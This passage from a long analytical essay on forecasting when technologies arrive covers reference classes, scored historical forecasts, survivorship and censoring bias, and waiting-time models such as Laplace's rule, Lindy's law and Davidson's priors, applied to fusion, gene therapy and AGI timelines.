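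Orkin and Motulsky gave one clue to a date, though not as a forecast. They pointed out that transplants of bone marrow and other organs had taken more than two decades, with frequent failures, to become accepted treatments. Counting two decades from the first approved gene therapy trial in 1990 gives 2010, and the first European approval came in 2012. But the estimate depends heavily on the comparison. Monoclonal antibodies, also a new kind of medicine, took 11 years from their invention in 1975 to a first approved drug in 1986, which would have suggested gene therapy by about 2001.

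## Base rates from past technology forecasts

Estimating gene therapy's timeline from how long transplants or antibodies took is a crude form of *reference class forecasting*, in which a forecaster bases a prediction on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the present case.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the use of base rates with a forecast he got wrong himself. In the 1970s he was helping to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. After about a year, he asked everyone on the team to write down how long the first draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on school curricula, how long similar teams had needed. Fox thought that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet the estimate he had written down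 minutes earlier was much the same as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky set out a procedure in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). The forecaster chooses a class of comparable past cases, finds the spread of their results, and places the present case within that spread, using whatever makes it look better or worse than average. People tend to trust such impressions too much, so the last step pulls the estimate back towards the class average:

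corrected estimate = average + r × (own estimate − average)

Here r, between 0 and 1, measures how well estimates of this kind have predicted past results. If similar textbooks took 8.5 years on average, the team estimates two years, and r is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 7.2 years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, brought the method into government planning. He and his colleagues had found that rail projects cost on average 45 per cent more than forecast. In 2004 he helped the British government use such records to set standard additions to budgets. Rail planners willing to accept a 50 per cent chance of overspending were to add 40 per cent, and those who wanted only a 20 per cent chance were to add 57 per cent. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, reviewers used these additions to raise the basic estimate of £255 million to £357 million at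 the higher risk and £400 million at the lower. The promoters had allowed £320 million. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, at a cost of £776 million, so the additions were justified but far too small.

Flyvbjerg had dozens of finished railways to learn from, but anyone forecasting a capability that nobody has achieved has only a handful of past cases, and people can dispute whether any of them is similar.

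### Choosing the class

The National Ignition Facility passed scientific breakeven in December 2022. Someone might ask in late 2026 how long after that a fusion plant will first supply a megawatt to an electricity grid.

Fission is the obvious comparison for fusion. Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, and a Soviet reactor at Obninsk began supplying a grid in June 1954, eleven and a half years later. The same interval after the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition in December 2022 would bring fusion power in mid-2034.

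But fusion is also a new way of making electricity, and other new ways took longer. Bell Labs made the first practical solar cell in 1954, and the first megawatt solar plant opened in California 28 years later. Charles Brush built a wind turbine to power his house in Cleveland in 1888, and a megawatt turbine first fed a grid 53 years later, in Vermont. If the reference class is fission, solar and wind, the median wait is 28 years, which puts fusion power at the end of 2050.

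Fission alone and a wider class that includes solar and wind are both defensible reference classes for fusion. Fission resembles fusion in its physics, its hazards and its reliance on governments, but it is a single case and the fastest of the three. Bhabha relied on it in 1955 and was badly wrong. The wider class has more cases, but solar and wind were delayed partly because coal was cheap and few people were trying, which is no longer true of fusion. To choose between the classes, a forecaster has to decide what caused the earlier delays, although base rates are appealing because they seem to avoid such questions.

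The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong's method for choosing a reference class more systematically. Five or more experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how close each one is to the target, and match its outcome to a possible outcome for the target. An administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. This makes it harder for forecasters to pick a class that gives the answer they want. It probably would not have corrected Bhabha's fusion forecast, since most experts in 1955 would have named fission as the closest match.

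### How often dated forecasts came true

Past technology forecasts make a larger reference class than inventions do. Several researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true.

The 1963–64 survey by RAND, a research institute in California, is one of the most useful because it covered two of the capabilities discussed above. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, 82 of whom answered at least one questionnaire (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). The respondents worked in six panels, with four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart. In the science panel, each expert estimated when an event would have an even chance of having happened. The experts then saw a summary of the panel's answers, with some of the dissenters' reasons, and could revise their estimates. This procedure, the *Delphi method*, is meant to let experts learn from each other without being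 swayed by the most forceful speaker.

The panel's median date for controlled fusion power was 1986, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1980 and 2000. For correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes, the median was 2000 and the middle half fell between 1990 and 2010. The panel was wrong about fusion power, but it was right about genes if the Paris trial reported in 2000 counts. The experts had agreed equally closely on both, as the middle half of their answers spanned 20 years each time.

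The discussion between rounds narrowed the range of opinion. The middle half of the answers on genes had at first covered 51 years. But a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate. Some dissenters thought gene correction would take longer or never come, because doctors would have to treat the embryo and would first need a way to grow a fetus outside the womb. Gene therapy turned out not to need that enabler.

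Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident a development would have occurred. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance date. For fusion, this ratio gives a 90 per cent date of about 2004.

More than half a century later, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked the RAND predictions along with those in 15 other documents. Mullins counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made 22 years ahead could be off by about six and a half years. By this rule, 11 of the 61 RAND forecasts that the team could check were right, or 18 per cent.

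The team checked 435 forecasts across all 16 documents and excluded 12 whose dates were more than 23 years off. The main results cover the remaining 423.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened close to the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% |
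| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% |

In the table, measured-trend forecasts did best and expert forecasts did worst, but this may be mainly because some subjects are easier to forecast than others. Half of the measured-trend forecasts were United Nations projections of population, which changes slowly. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, whose topics included gravity control and telepathy.

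Mullins also concluded that every method beat random guessing, but the figures do not support this. The team estimated that a random guess would be right 21 per cent of the time, more often than the experts were. It then tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing. The experts' shortfall was small enough to be chance, but that does not show that they did better than guessing.

The 21 per cent score for random guessing was calculated as if every event would happen within 59 years. Only a third of the events the experts predicted happened, and a guess about an event that never happens can't be right. Scaling the score down accordingly gives about 7 per cent, which the experts beat.

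*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group, found that experts were the best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. In Mullins's later sample, experts were the worst of the main groups at both. The earlier study also found that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, while Mullins found almost no difference between forecasts of ten years and forecasts of more than twenty. A larger follow-up in 2012, which New Space Economy summarises, extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. It also found that method and time horizon mattered, but it could not predict from a forecast's characteristics whether the forecast would be accurate.

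In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a famous list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight judges rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, 2002). About 45 per cent were rated accurate. Business use of computers was among the best predictions, and human hibernation among the worst. About 80 per cent of the predictions in computing and communications were accurate, a much higher share than in any other field.

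Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether this meant that they expected that many to come true. He notes that they separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds that imply chances of up to 83 per cent. They must have thought the main hundred likelier than that, so he concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

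The highest score comes from military forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected predictions that various writers had made in the 1990s about 2020. Ten military technologists judged them 76 per cent true on average, according to *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019). Forecasts about information technologies scored 87 per cent, and those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, scored 65 per cent. But many of the predictions were about features of weapons, such as laser guidance for some tank shells, which are much smaller steps than a new source of power. Unlike Mullins, the judges also had no strict rule about dates.

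Older forecasts did no better than Kahn and Wiener's. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from those years had come true or were coming true. Specialists in the relevant field were no more accurate than other people.

Few people have tried to score long-range forecasts of AI, since most were unresolved when researchers collected them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but AI Impacts, a research group, later traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering around twenty years, which resembles Bhabha's forecast for fusion, may reflect how far ahead people like to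 forecast more than what they know about AI.

### Doubts about the scores

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from such scores. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. The RAND panel, for example, expected "reliable" weather forecasts by about 1975 but did not say how reliable. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, so 50 per cent accuracy could mean that they were well calibrated, if they were 50 per cent sure, or overconfident, if they were 90 per cent sure. They had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

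Without a baseline, it is also impossible to know how hard the forecasts were, since anyone can score well by predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random-guess baselines that Mullins and Fye's group used. He prefers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts, which gave each question a fixed set of answers, so a random guesser's score is known. But few of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts had come due when he published his main results in 2005.

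Because of these problems, neither Mullins's figure of 37 per cent for technology forecasts nor Albright's 45 per cent can be treated as a precise base rate. But the broad collections of civilian forecasts all scored below one half, even though researchers used different rules to score them. So a confident date for a new technology twenty years away is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Inventions that have not arrived

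In *The Prediction of Inventions* (1937), the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan measured how long 19 inventions took to develop. People had voted them the most useful of those introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 176 years passed between the first idea and the first working model or patent. Practical use took another 24 years, commercial success 14 more and important use a further 12, for a total of 50 years after the first model or patent. The 176-year figure is less informative than the 50-year one because it depends on how far back one traces an idea, and people dreamed of flying in antiquity.

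All 19 inventions had succeeded, because people don't vote for inventions that never worked. Drawing conclusions only from successes is called *survivorship bias*. A list of successes leaves out every invention that has not arrived, so it makes waits look too short and arrival look certain.

For its first twenty years, the field-effect transistor, now the basic component of computer chips, would have been left off a list of technologies with a known missing enabler, because nobody could have named what was missing. In 1925 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a device that would use an electric field to control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor. Engineers at Bell Labs tried something similar in 1945 and saw almost no effect. John Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material underneath. A version that avoided the surface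 worked in 1953, but the design closest to Lilienfeld's did not work until Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, also at Bell Labs, grew a clean layer of oxide on silicon. They announced a working device in 1960.

Some technologies still lack their key enabler. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered aircraft. A bomber flew with a running reactor on board, but the reactor did not propel it, and engineers never found a light enough way to shield the crew from radiation. President Kennedy cancelled the programme once missiles could do the same job. Three years later, the RAND weapons panel still listed long-endurance aircraft, "perhaps nuclear-powered", among future systems.

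A space elevator would be a cable reaching from the ground to beyond geostationary orbit. The Soviet engineer Yuri Artsutanov described the idea in 1960. The cable needs a material far stronger for its weight than steel or Kevlar, and nobody can yet make one in useful lengths.

### Counting the unfinished cases

Statisticians call an unfinished wait *censored* because only its minimum length is known. Leaving such waits out biases the estimate, and so does treating them as if they had just ended.

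The table lists nine capabilities, most of them described earlier, with the year someone set out each one's principle and the year the capability first worked.

| Capability | Principle | First worked | Wait by 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1933 | 1942 | 9 |
| Gene therapy | 1972 | 2000 | 28 |
| Field-effect transistor | 1925 | 1960 | 35 |
| Laser | 1916 | 1960 | 44 |
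| Powered flight | 1809 | 1903 | 94 |
| General-purpose computer | 1834 | 1941 | 107 |
| Space elevator | 1960 | – | 66 so far |
| Fusion power | 1955 | – | 71 so far |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946 | – | 80 so far |

The waits in the six finished cases total 317 years, which gives a hazard rate of 1.9 per cent a year. If that rate is constant, the median wait is about 36 years. The three unfinished cases add 217 years of waiting and no arrivals. Including them lowers the hazard rate to six arrivals in 534 years, or 1.1 per cent a year, and raises the median wait by two-thirds, to about 61 years.

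The median wait depends on which years count as waiting. Hardly anyone has worked on nuclear aircraft since 1961, so it may be fairer to count only the 15 years of the programme, which gives a median of about 54 years. Assuming a constant hazard rate is also optimistic, because it implies that every capability is eventually achieved, and one that nobody wants any more may never arrive.

The estimate is probably still too short, because the three unfinished cases are famous ones and there must be many others that people have forgotten. Nine hand-picked cases can illustrate the correction, but they can't give a reliable base rate.

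The same bias affects the scored studies. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but could measure an error in years only for the 236 events out of 423 that had happened. Among the expert forecasts, the 19 events that happened came on average six years sooner than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious, but that average leaves out 39 other events they predicted that had not happened. Kahneman's textbook team faced a version of this problem too, because Fox's estimate of seven to ten years covered only the 60 per cent of teams that finished. If their finishing times were spread evenly over that range, half of the teams that finished would have done so after eight and a half years, but it would have taken nine and a half years for half of all the teams to finish.

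### Forecasts that lacked an enabler

A forecaster trying to date a capability whose enabler is missing would want the success rate of past forecasts made in the same position, but none of these studies reports it. Mullins recorded six characteristics of each forecast, including its method, subject and source, but not whether the technology lacked a necessary part. Fye and colleagues recorded nine. According to New Space Economy, one of them was the maturity of the technology, which had no significant effect on accuracy. Maturity is the closest measure in any of the studies, but it is a poor substitute because a field can be mature in most respects and still lack one essential part, as aeronautics lacked control in 1900.

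Forecasts about computing and information technology did best in three studies, by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti. Chips and communications improved steadily for decades, so many of those forecasts depended only on further improvement in existing technology. This is some indirect evidence that a missing enabler makes forecasts worse, but computing differs from other fields in other ways too, such as its rapid fall in cost.

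If forecasts that lack a key enabler come true less often than others, the overall success rate is too high for them. Suppose half of a set of technology forecasts lack an enabler, and 55 per cent of the other half come true on time. For the whole set to match Mullins's 37 per cent, only 19 per cent of the forecasts lacking an enabler could come true on time. The 55 per cent is invented, but any figure above 37 would put the rate for forecasts lacking an enabler below 37.

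Researchers could test this by sorting the forecasts on the old lists according to what experts knew at the time. The RAND panel's 31 scientific breakthroughs, listed in 1964, included cheap desalination, which needed better versions of existing plants, and control of gravity, which needed new physics. Sorting them would take judgement, and a sorter who knows the outcomes could easily call an enabler "missing" because the forecast failed. The lists would also contain few forecasts that depended on an unnamed enabler, since panel members could name only what they could imagine. Gordon and Helmer recognised this shortcoming in their survey. They had asked for breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, hoping that thinking about needs would lead the panel to inventions nobody could yet picture.

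## Waiting-time models for an enabler nobody can name

Even when nobody can yet picture the missing enabler, forecasters know roughly how long and how hard people have searched for it. A few simple models turn that record into a probability that it will be found within a given period. Forecasters need these models because they can't measure a remaining gap or predict when a specific component will arrive.

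### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The same reasoning applies to a search that has always failed. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as if the searchers had seen one success and one failure before they began.

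To find the chance that *m* further trials all fail, multiply the chances of each failure. Nearly everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's rule, after n years without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020 they had worked for 64 years without producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. The rule gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20 per cent, that they would succeed by the end of 2036.

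The forecast from Laplace's rule depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The chance of another decade without an earthquake is two-thirds if a seismologist counts those ten years as one failed trial, but 52 per cent if each year counts as a failed trial.

The remedy is to make the trials infinitely short. Suppose a search has gone *t* years without success, with *k* trials a year. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success within *x* more years is kx/(kt + kx + 1), which approaches x/(t + x) as *k* grows.

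### Lindy's law and a constant hazard rate

The formula x/(t + x) is one form of *Lindy's law*, the observation that things which don't wear out, such as ideas and technologies, tend to last longer the older they are. If a technology has gone nine years without a successor, the formula puts the chance of one within the next three years at 3/12, or a quarter, and within the next nine at a half.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different route. Suppose that today is a random moment in the wait. There is then a one in four chance that at least three-quarters of the wait is over, which means that after nine years, at most three remain. But today may not be a random moment. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that more people wonder when AGI will arrive as it gets closer, so a typical one lives near the end of the wait.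 If their number keeps doubling, half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival. Someone in 1960 could have used this argument to predict the same short wait, so it is a poor guide for any particular year.

"Expect another nine years" is also ambiguous, because nine years could be the average or the median remaining wait. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law as an average remaining lifetime proportional to age. If the average remaining wait is nine years, the chance of arrival within *x* years is 1 − (t/(t + x))², with t = 9. That chance reaches 25 per cent after 1.4 years and 50 per cent after 3.7. In the version with a median of nine years, very long waits are likely enough to make the average infinite.

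Under a constant hazard rate, by contrast, a forecaster learns nothing from a failed search. A rate of 7.4 per cent a year also gives a median wait of nine years, so the models are easy to compare.

| Model, after nine years without success | Within 3 years | Within 9 years | Within 30 years | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 23% | 47% | 75% | 90 |
| Lindy's law | 25% | 50% | 77% | 81 |
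| Constant hazard rate of 7.4% | 21% | 50% | 90% | 30 |

Under Laplace's rule and Lindy's law, the yearly chance of success falls as the search goes on because each failure is evidence that the enabler was hard to find all along. Someone who already knew the difficulty, say from dozens of similar searches, would learn nothing from another failure and should use a constant rate, but nobody knows how hard an unnamed enabler is to find. The constant-rate and falling-rate models nearly agree about the next decade but differ greatly on the chance of a very long wait.

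### Davidson's priors for AGI

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post by Tom Davidson, applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, and gets a 50 per cent chance of collapse in its first year. For AI, the rule implies a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years.

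Davidson replaced that starting point in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

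The forecaster picks a *first-trial probability*, 1/N. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within *m* more trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred an N of 300 with one trial per year, which gives a 16/379 chance of success by 2036, or about 4 per cent.

Davidson chose that number by comparing AGI with four reference classes. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, a figure he adjusted for survivorship bias. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested a probability below 1 in 130. Fourth, scientists are pursuing many transformative technologies at once, and a high first-trial probability for each would imply an implausible number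 of successes. He considered all four arguments weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, objected that there is no clear "first trial" and that nobody can sensibly assign it a probability. Restating the probability as the chance of success over a number of years avoids this problem. A first-trial probability of 1/N means an even chance of success within N − 1 years, and 1/300 means a 25 per cent chance in a century. People can argue about whether those odds would have been reasonable in 1956, though they will not agree to within a factor of three.

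Davidson also tried measuring effort instead of time. In one version a trial is a 1 per cent increase in all the researcher-years so far, and in another it is a 1 per cent increase in the computation used for the largest training run. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much effort AGI would take, so he treated each doubling as equally promising. His chances of AGI by 2036 were:

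| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The measures of effort give higher figures because effort was growing unusually fast. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 per cent a year, against 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than a year in a typical field. Computation was getting cheaper while companies spent more on it. Davidson averaged a cautious estimate of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion for the cost of the largest training run by 2036. Developers passed the cautious figure within about three years. Using only the aggressive figure would raise his central estimate based on computation from 15 to 20 per cent.

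Tom Davidson gave 30 per cent of his initial weight to each of three kinds of trial and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version of the model that had expected AGI by 2020. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

The first-trial probability matters most. With yearly trials, raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the chance of success by 2036 from 1.5 to 8.9 per cent. At 1 in 300, moving the start of the search from 1956 to 2000 increases the chance only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent if every year counts equally. But ancient societies made little technological progress in a year. When Davidson weighted each year by its progress,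 the period before 1956 counted as about 139 trials and the chance was 3.1 per cent.

Decades of failure are a weaker argument against AGI than many assume. Someone who first puts the yearly chance of success at 1 in 1,000 should lower it only to 1 in 1,064 after 64 years of failure. A forecast well below 5 per cent has to come from believing, before work began, that the task would take centuries.

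Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. If his central version is updated only on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8 to 4.6 per cent, even though AI improved enormously in the five years to 2025. He meant his estimate as a starting point to be adjusted with such evidence, so quoting it as a forecast for today is a misuse.

### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

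Some sceptics argue that AGI is far off because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can never achieve it, so researchers must first find a new *paradigm*, a different basic approach. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that needing a new paradigm would not necessarily mean a long wait.

He listed the main discoveries that led to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, and in 2017 the *transformer*, the network design that LLMs use. Training on human ratings turned LLMs into chatbots in 2022, and in 2024 developers trained them to reason at length before answering. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years for an advance of that size, and a 25 per cent chance of one within three. Deep learning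 is sixteen years old, so for an advance that large the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within a little over five. Someone who doubts that LLMs are enough for AGI should therefore allow about a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within three to five years, which is about when people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI.

#### Which discoveries count

Alexander's estimate uses only the date of the latest advance. Sevilla and Erdil also give a formula for several past arrivals. If *S* arrivals have occurred in the *T* years since the earliest, the chance of another within *x* years is 1 − (T/(T + x))^S. When *S* = 1, this is Lindy's law. The formula gives very different waits when applied to different parts of Alexander's list.

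| Advances counted | Lower quartile (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 3 | 9 |
| Networks with several layers, deep learning, transformer | 6 | 15 |
| Deep learning and the three advances after it | 1 | 3 |

The second row seems the fairest test of an advance at least as big as the transformer, and it roughly doubles the lower quartile. But the list contains only ancestors of LLMs, chosen in hindsight, and it omits backpropagation, the standard method of training networks with several layers, which became widely known in 1986. Adding it lowers the median to eleven years. Recognising an advance also takes time, so the next paradigm may already be in a paper that few people have read. Fermi split uranium more than four years before anyone realised it.

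#### Harder ideas and a growing field

Alexander argues that fields gain researchers over time, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant even if each paradigm is harder to find than the last. He adds that AI has grown unusually fast. He therefore calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound". The economic research that Davidson cites supports the claim about researchers, since their number grew exponentially through the twentieth century while technology advanced at a fairly steady rate.

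If growth only offsets the difficulty, however, the nine-year estimate already includes it, so it can't also shorten the wait. The wait shortens if growth speeds up, as it might once AI systems do much of the research. If each future year has twice as many trials as a past one, the median falls to four and a half years. The wait also shortens if ideas are not getting harder, because every researcher-year then counts equally, and with 11 per cent growth the field will match all its effort since 2017 in about four and a half years. If a collapse in funding halved the number of trials per year, the median would rise to eighteen years.

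Lindy's law is also not an upper bound for anyone who expected a long wait from the start. Davidson distrusts the inference that something that has lasted Y years will last about Y more, because people usually have other reasons to expect it to last. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had given a successor to the transformer a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the first year, remembering that 43 years passed between networks with several layers and deep learning. By Davidson's formula, that forecaster should now expect a median wait of 28 years, with a lower quartile of about nine.

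All these figures depend on the assumption that the past nine years were a real search. Alexander argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep improving, and that if progress stalled they would try the many proposals they already have. One reader of his essay thought this the strongest part of the argument, since every company would start searching at once. Another replied that companies are already working on every available route. If, for illustration, the search so far has run at a quarter of full strength, the nine years equal just over two years of full search, and the median wait under a full search would also be just over two years. Nobody has measured how much of the industry's research goes to alternatives.

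#### From paradigm to AGI

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on it. Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, and argues that companies could now give a new paradigm enormous computing power immediately. He has a point about the hardware, but his own list includes training on human ratings in 2022, so part of the delay was spent waiting for another discovery. After the discovery of fission, building a reactor still required pure graphite and uranium, and a new paradigm may also need other discoveries or materials.

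Any delay between finding the missing paradigm and building AGI leaves less time to find it. By Lindy's law, a successor to the transformer has a 36 per cent chance of arriving within five years. If turning it into AGI takes two years, the chance of AGI within five years is 25 per cent, and if it takes five, the chance is practically zero. With the two-year delay, an estimate based on the three advances since 1967 gives 14 per cent, and the forecaster who began at 5 per cent gets 10 per cent. So Alexander's estimate of a quarter is too precise, but his reply to the sceptics mostly holds up. Someone who believes that exactly one paradigm is missing has little reason to put the chance of AGI by the early 2030s near zero.

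### When several breakthroughs are missing

The capability may need more than one breakthrough. Under Lindy's law, the chance of at least *j* such advances within *x* years is (x/(t + x))^j, where *t* is the number of years already spent waiting. Each further advance multiplies the chance by the same fraction, because an early first success is evidence that such advances come easily, and this exactly offsets the time it used up. After nine years without a successor, the chance of two advances within three years is one in sixteen, and the median wait for both is about 22 years, compared with nine for just one.

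Davidson considered several goals that researchers pursue in parallel. If each had a 50 per cent chance of success in its first year and none had been completed since 1956, the chance of completing all of them by 2036 is 20 per cent for one goal, 4 per cent for two and 0.8 per cent for three. For three goals, the chance rises to 22 per cent by 2120. He left these figures out of his main estimate because they require a judgement about how many goals remain. Without that judgement, allowing for several goals barely changed his forecast, because only one might be left.

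*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) treats the number of missing breakthroughs as uncertain. In its model, each month is a trial with an uncertain chance of success, and AI that transforms the economy arrives after *n* successes, where *n* could be any whole number within set limits. Maresca was studying interest rates and chose the settings to match existing forecasts, so the resulting dates are not independent evidence. The model is still useful because it lets people state separately how many breakthroughs they think are missing and how hard each one is.

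Suppose each breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year once researchers have made the previous one. A forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one breakthrough is missing, a 30 per cent chance that two are and a 20 per cent chance that three are.

| Breakthroughs missing | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 65% | 88% | 7th year |
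| Two | 8% | 26% | 61% | 17th year |
| Three | 1% | 7% | 32% | 27th year |
| Unknown, weighted as above | 23% | 42% | 69% | 13th year |

Nearly nine-tenths of the chance that the capability arrives within five years comes from the possibility that only one breakthrough is missing. Two people who agree on how hard breakthroughs are can therefore give very different five-year forecasts if they disagree on how many are missing.

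The weights should also change with time. If ten years pass without success, the chance that only one breakthrough was missing falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Maresca's households learn only from the lack of a result. Real forecasters would also see some of the breakthroughs happen and, if they recognised them, would lower their estimate of how many remain.

The number of steps a capability requires affects the spread of a forecast as well as its middle. Suppose a capability will take 20 years on average. If it depends on one breakthrough with a constant hazard rate, there is a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within about two years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 46. If it depends on ten equal steps in sequence, the same range runs from 12 to 28 years, because fast and slow steps tend to cancel out. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds the same pattern in a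 model of self-improving AI. If progress comes in tiny steps, it becomes explosive after almost exactly 16.65 months. If it comes in a few large ideas, there is a 14 to 20 per cent chance that it becomes explosive within a year, but also a long tail of later dates. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs one great idea should therefore be less sure of a long wait than one who thinks it needs ten ordinary ones.

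## Bottleneck decomposition and the entry for unknown gaps

A forecaster who can name some of the missing enablers can date each one separately, whereas Maresca's model treats every missing breakthrough as equally hard. *Bottleneck decomposition* means listing the enablers a capability still needs, estimating when each will arrive, and combining the dates into one forecast. The list probably also needs an entry for enablers that nobody has thought of, and forecasters disagree about how large to make it.

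### Rules for combining the dates

If teams can work on the enablers at the same time, the capability arrives with the last of them, so the forecaster takes the latest date. Fermi's project, for example, looked for pure graphite and pure uranium in parallel. If work on one enabler can't start until the previous one is finished, the forecaster adds the time each one takes. Most projects mix the two. For fusion power, the forecaster takes the later of the dates for magnets and plasma physics, then adds the time needed to test wall materials. If either of two enablers would do, the forecaster takes the earlier date.

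When the dates are uncertain, a forecaster has to combine whole distributions and not just medians. Suppose a capability needs three independent enablers that people can work on in parallel, each with a constant hazard rate and a median wait of five years. The chance that any one of them arrives within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−t/5), so the chance that all three do is

(1 − 2^(−t/5))³

If a capability needs three enablers that arrive independently, each at a constant rate and with an even chance of arriving within five years, the chance that all three have arrived is one in eight after five years. It reaches one half after about 11.4 years.

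If there is a 50 per cent chance that the capability also needs a fourth, unnamed enabler that is as hard to find as the others, the chance above is multiplied by 1 − ½ × 2^(−t/5). The median moves only to about 12.3 years, because the fourth enabler will probably have been found by the time the slowest of the other three is. There is a 79 per cent chance that it has been found after 11.4 years.

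That result depends on the unnamed enabler being no harder than the rest, which is doubtful because nobody is working on it deliberately. If the median wait for it is 20 years, the joint median rises to about 16 years and the joint 90th-percentile wait nearly doubles.

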